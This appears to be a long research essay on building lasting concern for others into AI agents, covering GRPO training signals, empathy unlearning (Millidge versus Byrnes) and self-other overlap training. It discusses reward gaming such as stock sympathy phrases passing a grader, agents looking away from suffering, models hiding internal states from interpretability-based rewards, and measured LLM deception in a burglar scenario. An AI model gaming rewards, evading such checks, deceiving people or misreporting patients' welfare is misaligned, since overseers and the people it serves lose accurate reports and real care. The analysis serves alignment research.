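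It is unclear how well the definition fits human happiness. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, but predictions from reward alone did about as well (0.59). The game's expected rewards were close to zero, so reward and prediction error were too similar to tell apart.

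A designer could keep the signal from disappearing by fixing the agent's value estimate below the lowest total reward it could possibly get. The agent's happiness would then be positive at every step, but Daswani and Leike note that such an agent would not act sensibly. A carer with the same low estimate for every situation would be pleasantly surprised whether it helped or not, and would have no reason to prefer helping.

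### Eight considerate replies

GRPO compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt, so it has no learning signal when they all score the same. Suppose a language model writes eight replies to someone in distress, and a grader gives 1 to a considerate reply and 0 to a careless one. If all eight score 1, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that when only two scores are possible, an advantage depends only on how many replies got each score. The formulas are those already given for a separately normalized care reward, with $p$ now the share of careless replies in the group.

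| Considerate replies out of 8 | Advantage of each considerate reply | Advantage of each careless reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

One careless reply in eight therefore produces a strong correction. This signal differs from a habituated response, which stays weak while the stimulus continues, because it returns under the same stimulus as soon as behavior worsens.

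When the learning signal returns, it pushes the model towards whatever the grader accepts. Wang and colleagues are concerned that a model that guesses the right answer gets the same advantage as one that reasons its way there. If a stock phrase of sympathy happened to satisfy the grader while the other seven replies in its group failed, it would get an advantage of +2.65.

The correction also requires the care reward to remain part of training. If designers remove it and keep training the model for other goals, training no longer corrects slips in care. If they stop training altogether, slips also go uncorrected, but the weights no longer change. Concern that was never rewarded never had this correction.

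Training must also sample slips to correct them, and this happens less often as they become rarer. If the model slips in 0.1% of its replies, only about one in 125 groups of eight replies contains a slip. A lone slip always gets −2.65, so the total correction falls roughly in proportion to the slip rate. If training on other tasks disturbs the model at a steady rate, the slip rate should settle above zero, where the correction balances the disturbance. This is a deduction from the formula, and real disturbances may not be steady.

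The correction also disappears when every reply fails. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in safety training, where a group of replies that are all unsafe gives the model no direction towards safe ones. The paper's remedy includes training on a safe reference reply when the advantages collapse. If a model stopped showing any consideration in some type of conversation, it would probably need similar outside help, because none of its own replies would score better than the rest.

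Other rewards can cancel the correction for a careless reply if the program adds them to the care score. Suppose seven replies are considerate but fail the user's task, while the eighth is careless but completes it. If each reward is worth 1, all eight replies total 1 and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues give a three-answer example of such a tie. If completing the task is worth 1.1 instead, the careless reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and each considerate one gets −0.38, so training reinforces the careless reply.

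### Drift in mastered behaviour

A model's behaviours all depend on the same weights, so updates from other prompts can disturb a behaviour that no longer gets its own corrections. Two teams have looked for this effect in reasoning tasks, but not in care.

In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using 16 answers per problem. They called a problem mastered if all 16 were right. Mastered problems grew to about a quarter of each batch, but after one more update the model answered them correctly only about 95% of the time. They attribute this to drift, but chance could explain much of it. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting 16 right answers in a row, so the problem could look mastered and later appear to slip without any change in the model.

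Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, went back to mastered problems 1,275 times during training, and in 269 cases (21%) the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. The same objection, lucky selection, applies to that figure, but they also ran a controlled comparison. Copies of one saved model reviewed the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 training steps. Immediate review kept more problems fully mastered, and its advantage grew with the delay. Lucky selection can't explain this difference, because the copies reviewed the same problems. The result suggests that a mastered behaviour benefits from occasional practice while other training continues.

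Reviewing mastered problems can take up only a small share of training. Qin's team keeps them in a queue and uses them for about 2% of training prompts. A problem leaves the queue if the model answers it perfectly and rejoins if it doesn't. On eight tests of reasoning about images, this raised average accuracy from 60.25% with plain GRPO to 64.06%, and larger shares of review brought no further gain. A designer could reserve a similar share of training for conversations in which the model already behaves considerately, but nobody appears to have tried this for care.

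Another option is to penalize changes in the learned behaviour. Liao and colleagues penalize the model if its distribution of answers to a mastered problem changes by more than a set margin in one update. This penalty can apply before the model fails, though changes smaller than the margin could still add up over many updates. GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model also applies when advantages are zero, but it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, so it preserves consideration only if the original model was considerate.

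### Filtering out uniform groups

Groups in which every answer gets the same score are common. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that such groups made up between 30% and 99% of each batch in two mathematics runs. They are most frequent early in training, when the model fails at everything, and near the end, when it succeeds at nearly everything. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that their share was about 40% in a household-task simulation. These groups also shrink the update, because the program averages over the whole batch. If half the answers have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them.

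Many engineers therefore discard uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with both right and wrong answers. Adding this filter raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

A filter of this kind does little direct harm to a mastered care behaviour. It discards groups of eight considerate replies, which had no reward signal anyway, and keeps any group in which one reply slips. If half of all groups are uniform, the program samples about twice as many prompts to fill the batch. This roughly doubles both the number of care slips it finds and the number of groups that push the model in other directions, so their ratio stays the same.

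The harm comes from filtering only on correctness, as *DAPO* does. If a designer added a care reward but left that filter unchanged, the program would discard a group of eight correct answers even if one was callous, so callous answers on easy tasks would go uncorrected. *DAPO* also omits the penalty for drifting from the original model, so nothing else would keep the behaviour from changing.

Filtering before the model has written any replies is riskier. *Act Only When It Pays* reports that prompts found uninformative in one pass through the training data tend to remain so in the next few, and uses this to skip them before sampling. Such a method would tend to skip conversations with a long record of considerate replies, and a new slip would go unnoticed until the program sampled one of those conversations again. The method skips prompts with some probability rather than permanently, so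 the slip should eventually be found, but drift would have longer to accumulate.

Le and colleagues' method trains the model on uniform groups instead of discarding them. If every answer is right, it still reinforces all of them, more strongly at words the model was unsure about. On 500 mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.73% with this method and 83.00% with GRPO. Filtering as in *DAPO* gave 68.20% with the same number of sampled answers and 84.98% with several times as many.

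Applied to care, this method would continue to reinforce considerate replies after the last failure. The reinforcement would still fade as the model became certain of its wording. But the formula implies that it would return if other training made the model less certain, perhaps before any reply had failed. In Qin and colleagues' image-reasoning tests, the method averaged 61.89%, better than GRPO but worse than regular review.

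### When the thousandth person adds less than the first

Utility flattens when it is a concave function of the number of people helped, meaning that each extra person adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of that number, the first person adds 1 and the thousandth adds $\sqrt{1000} - \sqrt{999}$, or about 0.016. This is true even if the agent has learned the function perfectly and the thousandth person is in as much pain as the first.

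People's responses to large numbers can be even flatter. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If value had grown with the square root of the number of birds, saving 200,000 would have been worth ten times as much as saving 2,000. Each person considered only one number, so this was not habituation.

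Under a concave care drive, helping a newcomer is worth less the more people the drive already counts. Whether that decline lasts depends on who is counted. If the drive counts everyone the agent has ever helped, the value of helping the next person falls permanently, much as a novelty bonus does. If it counts the people who are currently well, the value rises again when some of them fall ill, so the decline is a form of satiation.

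A designer can avoid this by applying the curve to each person's welfare separately and adding the results. With a square root, raising someone's welfare from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.5, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.21. The agent then gives priority to whoever is worst off, and the thousandth person counts as much as the first.

### Diminishing utility and diminishing effort

A flatter utility function doesn't necessarily make an agent try less hard. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, makes this argument about money. They want companies to train AI systems for which each extra dollar adds less utility, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A system with bad goals might then prefer modest wages to a risky attempt at seizing power. An obvious worry is that such a system would work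 less as it grew richer.

MacAskill and Thornley reply that this reads too much into utility functions, which in their account describe only preferences between gambles. If going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001, the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. That preference doesn't determine how hard the agent will work for the extra dollar. Rich people tend to work less for a dollar because they mind the effort, and MacAskill and Thornley think developers can probably avoid giving AI systems an aversion to effort, for example by training a system to work equally hard for a dollar whether it has $10 or $1,000.

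The argument works for a carer that gives up nothing by helping. Helping the thousandth person adds 0.016 and doing nothing adds 0, so an agent that always takes the better option will help. It would do the same if its utility were the number of people helped, or the square of that number, because all three functions increase with every person.

The resources used in helping can change the result. Suppose each act of help uses food or time worth 0.05 on the same scale as the square root. The agent helps the hundredth person, which adds 0.0501, but stops before the 101st, which would add only 0.0499. Removing an aversion to effort would not prevent this, because food and time are scarce even for an agent that never tires.

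The agent stops helping because the curve applies to care but not to cost. A designer could instead measure the cost in people, subtract it from the number helped, and take the square root of the result. If helping each person has a cost equivalent to 0.05 people, each act adds 0.95 inside the root, so helping always increases utility, even for the thousandth person. The agent would still be cautious about gambles. Leaving costs aside, it would choose to rescue 40 people for certain over an even chance of rescuing 100 or none, though the gamble saves 50 on average. MacAskill and Thornley's conclusion can therefore hold when helping has a cost, if the curve covers care and cost together.

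These examples assume that the agent always picks the better option. Many trained agents choose partly at random, and pick the better option less reliably when the gap in value is small. Softmax is a common rule for choosing this way. With its randomness setting at 0.1, an agent with the square-root utility would choose free help over doing nothing 99.995% of the time for the first person, but 54% of the time for the thousandth. Moving the cost inside the root doesn't solve this, because the gap still shrinks. GRPO could counteract it during training, because a gap of 0.016 produces the same advantages as a gap of 1 if nothing else in the group's scores varies.

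## Whether concern based on similarity to oneself is unlearned

A designer can build concern for others into an agent's reward, but some researchers think it could also arise by accident. Another's pain resembles one's own, so an agent rewarded only for its own comfort might come to dislike both. But the agent loses nothing when someone else is hurt, so further experience should teach it that the other's pain doesn't matter. An agent that keeps learning would probably unlearn this kind of concern, unless believing that someone is suffering itself triggers a reward or penalty.

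### Concern as a by-product

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argued that concern can arise by accident. Animals can't try out every situation, so they have to predict how good or bad an unfamiliar one will be. Millidge proposes that the brain does this in two stages. A world model compresses sensory input into an internal description, and a learned reward model turns that description into an expected reward.

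A world model that compresses efficiently reuses concepts, because unrelated concepts for "my pain" and "your pain" would need about twice the storage and twice the data. It therefore represents "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" similarly, and a reward model that has learned to rate the first as bad will rate the second as somewhat bad too. This gives the agent a motive to prevent another's pain, although its rewards have never depended on anyone else.

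Suppose the description of an injury can include three features: the general idea of pain, details found only in the agent's own injuries, and details found only in other people's. Each feature has a weight that starts at 0, and the predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. Each of the agent's own injuries brings a reward of −1. Standard learning divides this reward equally between the two features present, so the general idea of pain and the agent's own details each end up with a weight of −0.5. When the agent first sees someone else hurt, it therefore predicts a reward of −0.5.

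This spillover is stronger the more similar the other is to the agent. If nine in ten of the features describing the agent's own injuries were absent from another's, the prediction for the other's injury would be −0.1. Millidge cites evidence that people empathize more with members of their own group and with closely related species, as the theory predicts. An AI system in a data centre has no body like ours, which should weaken the effect, though Millidge hopes that training on human text will bring its concepts closer to human ones.

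Rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so also gives another rat a painful shock. Millidge takes this as a sign that empathy is widespread among mammals. But the rats would also refuse if a separate mechanism for concern had evolved.

### Tofu, feta and the missing reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, replied with an analogy in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may like feta on first seeing it. One bite is enough to correct this. Adults form separate opinions of the two foods, even though their descriptions overlap, because the foods have different consequences.

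Byrnes argues that a world model would be useless if it could not tell "I am eating tofu" from "Ahmed is eating tofu", since only the first requires the agent to chew. Once the two descriptions differ at all, the reward model can learn to treat them differently. If the agent's own meals are followed by reward and Ahmed's are not, the predicted reward for Ahmed's meals falls to zero. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but expects the effect to disappear within minutes.

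In the three-feature example, the agent predicts −0.5 when it sees another person's injury, but the reward is 0, so the prediction error is +0.5. Learning raises the weights of both features present until the weight for the general idea of pain is −0.25 and the weight for the other person's details is +0.25. These add up to 0, so the agent no longer expects anything bad from another person's injury.

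The correction also makes the agent underestimate its own injuries, predicting −0.75. The next time it is hurt, the error pushes the weight for the general idea of pain down to −0.375 and the prediction for another's injury to −0.125, which restores a quarter of the original concern. If long spells of watching others then alternate with injuries to the agent, each cycle restores a quarter as much concern as the one before. The weights settle at −1/3 for the general idea, −2/3 for the agent's own details and +1/3 for the other person's.

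The general idea of pain still carries a negative weight at the end, although the agent no longer has any motive to help. This fits Byrnes's distinction between overlap in meaning and overlap in motivation, of which only the first lasts. An agent can still use the same concepts to understand its own pain and another's without caring about the other's pain.

In comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes briefly wondered whether regularization might preserve some concern, but didn't work out how. Regularization penalizes large weights, which discourages a network from drawing fine distinctions. In the three-feature example, it can preserve concern only by making the agent worse at predicting its own pain. If both kinds of injury are equally common and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the prediction for another's injury settles at −0.03 instead of 0. A penalty ten times as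 large keeps it at −0.125, but the agent then predicts only −0.625 for its own injuries.

### How unlearning differs from habituation

Unlike habituation, this unlearning depends on the absence of reward. If the agent received a real penalty of −0.5 every time it saw another injured, its prediction of −0.5 would be correct and would not change with repetition.

A rest would not restore the agent's concern, because the weights in the example change only when the agent sees or suffers an injury. Animals, by contrast, partly recover an extinguished response after a pause. Meeting someone new would not restore the concern either, because the agent has learned to discount the details of other people's injuries in general. In a repeated-need test, an injury to the agent during the rest period would restore some concern. The experimenter might mistake this for recovery from habituation, so the test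 would have to prevent such injuries.

Unlearning also requires continued learning. If training stops before the agent has seen many unrewarded cases, the spillover stays in its weights. For most language models, the objection therefore applies to training rather than to each conversation.

### Whether people lose concern this way

Byrnes raised this objection in 2023, with chocolate as the example, and added that adults have empathy, so something must prevent learning from removing it. Millidge answered that learning often does remove it. In Millidge's view, people generally lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and become desensitized to both very bad and very good experiences after watching many of them.

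Byrnes agreed that someone who saw people punched in the stomach every day might stop cringing, but suspected this would mostly be because they had learned to direct their attention elsewhere. Millidge thought the response was more likely to fade because false predictions are corrected, especially for pleasant feelings. If attention followed what feels good, people should seek out others' happiness, and their response to it should not fade.

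The brain scans by Preis and colleagues don't settle this. No student was hurt after seeing a painful picture, so every picture went unrewarded. Unlearning would therefore predict the decline seen in the scans. But the students had presumably seen other people in pain for about two decades without being hurt themselves. If unlearning were quick and nothing opposed it, they should have had little response left when they entered the scanner.

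One possible explanation is that bodily reflexes tolerate many false alarms. In the discussion below *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes gives the example of a flash in the corner of the eye that precedes a blow 2% of the time. Tensing the stomach every time is sensible, because 50 wasted flinches do less harm than one unprotected blow. A learning process suited to such reflexes would respond only weakly to each false alarm. This could preserve a cringe at someone else's injury, but it would do less to preserve a care drive, which has to change plans, not just tense muscles.

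Millidge's other explanation is that the brain intercepts the false prediction. Another mechanism might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, then issue a real reward or penalty, which could produce both shared happiness and pleasure at an enemy's misfortune. This is a substantial concession to Byrnes, since lasting concern would then depend on an added mechanism and not on similarity alone. They still disagree, mostly about how much of human empathy needs such a mechanism to keep it from being unlearned.

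A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that no extra mechanism is needed if other people's well-being predicts one's own, as it does for a small child who depends on its parents. In the three-feature example, if one in five of the injuries the agent sees were followed by an injury to itself, its prediction for another's injury would settle near −0.2. Byrnes replied that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. If so, concern learned this way should weaken when the dependence ends, so it would be a poor basis for a carer that doesn't depend on its patients.

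### A reward triggered by belief

Byrnes's own solution, in *Social drives 1* (2025), is to put the generalization before the reward instead of after it. In his example, evolution could equip the brain to detect a large spider in view and issue a penalty. It could not build a direct detector for a spider that is nearby but out of sight, because the eyes receive no sign of it. The only clue is that the two situations involve many of the same ideas.

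If generalization happens only downstream of the reward, in the value estimate, the agent will at first fear the spider when it can't see it. But it receives no penalty while the spider is out of sight, so it unlearns this fear and can then stop being afraid by closing its eyes. If the system that issues the reward also generalizes, believing that the spider is there brings a real penalty. That penalty keeps confirming the value estimate, so the agent stays afraid with its eyes closed.

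Byrnes thinks human sympathy works the same way. A friend's suffering feels bad even when the friend is far away, because believing that the friend is suffering triggers a penalty. The table compares the two arrangements for an agent that is not hurt itself during the sequence. The spillover starts at −0.5, and each sighting is assumed to remove a fifth of the prediction error. In the upstream case, believing that someone is suffering brings a penalty of −0.4.

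| Earlier sightings of suffering | Predicted reward, downstream only | Predicted reward, with upstream penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.16 | −0.43 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| 20 | −0.01 | −0.40 |

Suppose helping would avert the predicted loss, while a competing task is worth 0.2. The agent without the upstream penalty switches to the task after the fifth sighting, while the agent with the penalty always prefers to help. Like the examples with homeostatic drives, this is a result about a formula, and it assumes that the penalty for the belief doesn't shrink.

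That assumption needs a defence, because recognizing suffering is also partly learned. Byrnes proposes that a short-term predictor lets the reaction spread from a friend who is present to one who is merely in mind. If every thought of an absent friend counted as a false alarm, the predictor could learn to distinguish absent friends from present ones, and the original problem would recur in the predictor. A designer could avoid this by correcting the predictor only when the truth is available, such as when the agent can check on the friend. This is an inference from the structure of the proposal and has not been tested in a trained agent.

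In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes notes that nearly all reward functions in AI depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world, whereas a reward for believing that someone is well has to read the agent's internal state. This is risky if training can change the agent's beliefs as well as its behaviour, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty for believing that someone is suffering may be to represent the suffering in a form the reward function doesn't detect.

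Byrnes discusses this danger in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). The proposed brain-like design separates beliefs from desires. Beliefs are updated according to how well they predict the world, and reward updates only desires, so a penalty for believing that a friend is in pain doesn't directly erase the belief. Language models lack this separation, and Byrnes thinks a straightforward version of interpretability-in-the-loop training is almost certainly a very bad idea for them.

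Even with separate beliefs, an agent could happen to find a way of thinking about a patient that doesn't set off the penalty, and reward would then make it think that way more often. It could also look away. An upstream reward therefore protects concern from being unlearned but doesn't guarantee that the agent will help.

### Concern learned from shared rewards

A team led by the psychologist Yi Zhang tested whether people can learn concern from personal reward. Their paper, *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. Participants watched a cartoon character experience good and bad events, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle, and gained or lost money after each scene. The character's happiness predicted a gain for some participants and a loss for others.

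The first group later reported more empathy for the character in new situations, including scenes that brought no reward. *How the Brain Learns to Care*, Wachtel's account from the researchers' university, reports that they also worked harder for rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character and sometimes lost points if they chose the one it would like. Those who had learned to link the character's happiness with gains were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

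The learned concern carried over to new scenes and affected choices that had a cost. This may not contradict Byrnes, who expects feelings that no longer predict reward to disappear promptly, because unlearning takes time. If each unrewarded scene removed 5% of the association, 60% would remain after ten scenes, and a short test could not distinguish this from permanent concern. Wachtel calls the effect subtle, and neither that account nor the paper's abstract reports its size or duration. A stronger test would show participants many unrewarded scenes and track their empathy throughout.

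The comparison between the two groups also doesn't show what caused the difference. Part of it may have arisen because some participants came to care less about a character whose happiness cost them money.

Byrnes could also accept another explanation. *Social drives 1* proposes that the sympathy reward depends on whether the brain classes someone as a friend or an enemy, and that people who have made one's life better tend to count as friends. The payments may have led participants' brains to class the character as a friend, and their existing sympathy would then have produced real rewards of its own. In that case their concern could last indefinitely, while an artificial agent without built-in sympathy would lose its concern after the same training. The experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a simple association between happiness and money.

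### Training overlap between self and other

If similarity tends to lose its influence as the agent learns, a designer could keep restoring that influence. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, trained networks to process statements about themselves and about others more similarly. They ran pairs of sentences through a language model, such as one in which "you" plan to steal an object and one in which "Bob" does, and measured the difference between the model's activations for the two sentences at one layer. They then trained the model to reduce that difference.

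They measured deception, not care. In the test, the model plays someone who wants to steal an expensive object, and a burglar called Bob asks which room it is in. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deceptive.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

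Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. Overlap training also nearly eliminated deception by the two larger models in a treasure hunt and an escape room that were not part of the training. The smallest model still deceived in 99.7% of treasure hunts and 59% of escape rooms. All three models still predicted where Bob would think an object was with 95% to 100% accuracy, so they could still distinguish themselves from Bob.

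That distinction matters for Byrnes's argument because unlearning needs only some difference that the reward model can use. Replying to Byrnes in online comments, Vaiana reports that in toy settings the team easily trained networks that had almost perfect measured overlap but could still tell self from other. Overlap at the measured layer therefore doesn't rule out a difference elsewhere. Vaiana also acknowledges that the team hasn't shown that the change in behaviour generalizes robustly.

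Making the two descriptions identical would not solve the problem either. In the three-feature example, the agent would then have to make the same prediction for both kinds of injury, and that prediction would settle at the average reward. If its own injuries and other people's were equally common, it would predict −0.5 for each. A carer that saw nine injuries to others for each one of its own would predict −0.1 for both, so its concern for others would be weak and it would also be careless about its own safety.

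Carauleanu and colleagues came closer to testing resistance to unlearning in a simulation with two moving agents. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know tended to follow the blue one. The blue agent earned a reward when the red one was near the false landmark, and over 40,000 episodes it learned to lead the red agent there. The researchers then trained the blue agent for another 10,000 episodes with the same deceptive reward, a penalty for low overlap, and a penalty for large changes from its previous movements. It ended up behaving much more like an agent trained without any incentive to deceive.

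So overlap training can counteract a reward that favours the opposite behaviour, at least while the overlap penalty is applied. Byrnes's argument concerns what happens without such a penalty. No published experiment appears to have removed the penalty and continued training on the reward for deception, which would show whether the agent goes back to misleading its partner.

The simulation is also a doubtful model for care because of how it defined self and other. The "self" input was a scene with the red agent out of sight, and the "other" input was the same scene with the red agent nearby. Training the network to respond similarly to both encourages the blue agent to behave as if it were alone. An agent that ignores its partner has no reason to mislead it, so it goes straight to the goal. In the food-sharing setting, the same training could produce an agent that doesn't feed its hungry partner,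 even though it never deceives it.

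## Looking away from distress instead of relieving it

Vicarious distress is a negative internal signal that an agent gets from perceiving or believing that another is suffering. It can stop the agent from unlearning its concern, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid perceiving or believing this. The agent can reduce the distress by helping or by no longer registering the suffering. If looking away is easier than helping, the agent will neglect people even though its care drive is as strong as ever. There is good evidence that people often choose not to share others' feelings, but weaker evidence that they do so to escape distress.

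### The price of looking away

Suppose that an agent receives a distress penalty of 0.5 when it notices a person in pain. Helping carries a penalty of 0.2, looking away carries a penalty of 0.02, and either action completely removes the agent's distress penalty. Helping then has a net gain of 0.30 and looking away has a net gain of 0.48, so the agent looks away. Nothing in the agent has weakened, though this might look like compassion fatigue to an observer.

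Strengthening the drive wouldn't change the choice. If the distress doubles to 1, the gains become 0.80 and 0.98, and looking away is still better by 0.18. Both actions remove all of the distress, so only their penalties affect the choice. A designer who mistook the neglect for habituation and raised the coupling weight would not correct it.

Looking away could also develop gradually, as habituation does. An agent that starts out helping and discovers by trial and error that it can look away will help less and less until its behaviour levels off. But a rest wouldn't restore its helping, and it would probably look away from a new partner too. It would help again as soon as it could no longer look away. The repeated-need test stops the agent from leaving, but the agent can stay and ignore its partner, so the experimenter would also have to record what the agent attends to and include trials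 in which it can't avoid the partner's signal.

An agent that can predict distress may avoid the sufferer altogether. Under a homeostatic reward, meeting the sufferer reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. Relieving the distress restores that 0.5, but the act of helping subtracts 0.2. Meeting and helping the sufferer therefore yields −0.2 overall, while staying away yields 0.

### Coupled agents that cannot look away

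No published simulation appears to have let an empathic agent stop sensing its partner's state. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents could move apart in the open field, but the program fed the partner's energy level into the helper's drive at any distance. When the helper had to read its partner's expression instead, it could always see the expression. Reward did not affect how the helper learned to read expressions. If it had, the helper might have learned to read every expression as a contented one.

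The formulas can be used to calculate how much reward the agent would have earned by looking away. In the food-sharing setting, a hungry partner adds about 1.50 to the helper's drive. Feeding the partner earns 1.47, because even a partner with high energy adds a little to the drive. An action that removed the partner's contribution to the drive would earn the full 1.50. The agent would lose this reward if it looked back at a partner who was still hungry, but would keep it if it never looked back.

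Sanyal's controller could not look away either. In the corridor, a helper without coupling finished with an energy of 0.745 and its partner with 0.02, compared with 0.605 and 0.27 when the helper was coupled. Sanyal counts any rise above the partner's starting energy as a rescue, so helping could leave the helper with some distress, whereas looking away would remove all of it. Since the controller responds only to its own internal state, it would probably have looked away if that option existed and took little energy.

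Ending the episode when the partner dies makes the helper lose its own future rewards, but this discourages neglect only if those rewards are large enough. In the first example, where looking away is better by 0.18, the helper would have to expect more than 0.18 from the rest of the episode. In the food-sharing setting, an uncoupled agent can expect almost nothing, because if it eats at every step its energy stays high and its drive doesn't change. This may be why Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents neglected their partners even though doing so cut their own episodes short. If an agent could look away, its partner's death would also end the episode before the agent had to look back, so the agent would keep the 1.50.

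Sanyal let the episode continue after the partner's death to avoid creating hidden incentives. Under Sanyal's equations, a partner with no energy adds the largest possible distress for as long as the program includes it. Removing a dead partner from a homeostatic drive would lower the drive and so reward the agent for the death. If the episode has to end, the program can calculate the last reward from the partner's actual condition. Apart from discounting, this cancels whatever the agent gained by looking away.

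### Byrnes's five failures of sympathy

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways a person's sympathy can fail to respond to suffering. The table's right-hand column restates each in terms of Yoshida and Man's coupled drive.

| Failure in a person | Equivalent in a coupled drive |
|---|---|
| Not paying attention to the sufferer | The partner's need is missing from the drive |
| Not seeing a person, for example by focusing on a deformity instead of the face | The agent doesn't recognize the partner as something that has needs |
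| Seeing an enemy, whose suffering feels good | The coupling weight is negative |
| Seeing someone unimportant | The coupling weight is close to zero |
| Believing that the sufferer is fine | The agent's estimate of the need is too low |

Byrnes argues that people have a motive to bring about any of these failures, because sympathy is unpleasant when someone is suffering. The simplest way is to think about something else, but people can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or is really doing well. In a machine, underestimating need may be the hardest failure to notice, because an agent that wrongly believes its patients are comfortable will also report that they are.

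Byrnes asks why people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. One reason is that it is pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. Anxiety also draws attention to a problem involuntarily, and love or a general wish for company may keep people close to the sufferer. An artificial agent with only vicarious distress would have none of these reasons to keep looking.

Adding a desire for approval would only partly help. Byrnes discusses how people often blame someone who gets involved in a problem without solving it, even when they don't blame those who did nothing. The proposed explanation is that people can tell how much someone cares from how they behave around a sufferer, but can tell almost nothing from their absence. An agent that wanted approval would have a reason to help once it was with a sufferer, but also a reason to avoid sufferers. It might also learn to display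 concern, since Byrnes notes that people give credit to someone who visibly tried hard and failed.

### How often people choose empathy

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, measured avoidance by asking people to choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. In the basic version, each choice led to a photograph of a person. The instructions for one deck were to share and describe the person's feelings, and for the other to stay detached and describe outward features such as age. Across 11 online studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck 35.5% of the time. The task did not ask them to help anyone, so the burden of helping is unlikely to explain their choices.

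People also chose empathy less often as the trials went on. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2% per trial, which would cut them by more than half over 40 trials. The decline was smaller among people who found empathy less demanding. This resembles habituation, but the researchers were measuring willingness to engage, so people who chose the empathy deck on the last trial may have felt as much as they did on the first.

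Distress can't be the whole explanation, because people also avoided sharing happiness. In three of the studies, they chose empathy 34–38% of the time for happy faces and 35–41% of the time for angry or sad ones. Cameron and colleagues attribute the avoidance to mental effort. In two other studies, they gave participants false feedback about their skill at empathizing and describing. Participants told they were better than 95% of people at empathy but only average at describing chose empathy 48% and 51% of the time. Those told the opposite chose it 22% and 33% of the time. Because the feedback changed people's confidence in both tasks, the studies don't show how much of the effect came from making empathy seem easier.

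The importance of the alternative is clearer in *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (Moche, Noryd and colleagues, 2025). The 296 participants chose empathy 34% of the time for individuals and 53% of the time for groups. On a five-point scale, they rated sharing a group's feelings about as effortful as sharing an individual's (3.46 and 3.56). But they rated describing a group as more effortful than describing an individual (3.30 and 2.74), so staying detached saved less effort with groups. This fits the idea that people compare the effort of empathy with the effort of the alternative, although the group photographs also showed more body language and a wider range of expressions.

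Later studies have found the same avoidance, though not always as strongly. *Motivational effects on empathic choices* reports it across seven experiments with 1,348 people. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a study of 41 people with and without brain damage, participants chose to share another person's feelings 42% of the time. In a similar study of 65 people, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, the figure was 45%, which was not significantly below half. Participants in both studies avoided empathy more clearly when choosing between judging another person's feelings and judging their own.

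### Compassion for one child and for eight

People sometimes feel less for many victims than for one, which psychologists call the collapse of compassion. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed that people suppress their feelings for large groups because they expect those feelings to be overwhelming or too demanding. Their proposal builds on an older theory that seeing someone else in an emergency causes unpleasant arousal, which people reduce by helping if that is easy and by escaping if it isn't.

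In their first experiment, 120 students read about either one child or eight children from Darfur. Half knew they would later be asked how much they would donate. Those who weren't expecting this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who were expecting it felt slightly less for eight, although this difference was not statistically significant on its own.

In the second experiment, 60 students rated how upset they were from moment to moment for a minute. Only those who were good at regulating their emotions were less upset by larger groups. Their distress for larger groups did not rise and then fall, which suggests that they prevented the feeling instead of suppressing it afterwards. In the third experiment, with 112 students, those told to stay detached were less upset by eight children than by one. Among those told to let themselves feel, the number of children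 made no significant difference.

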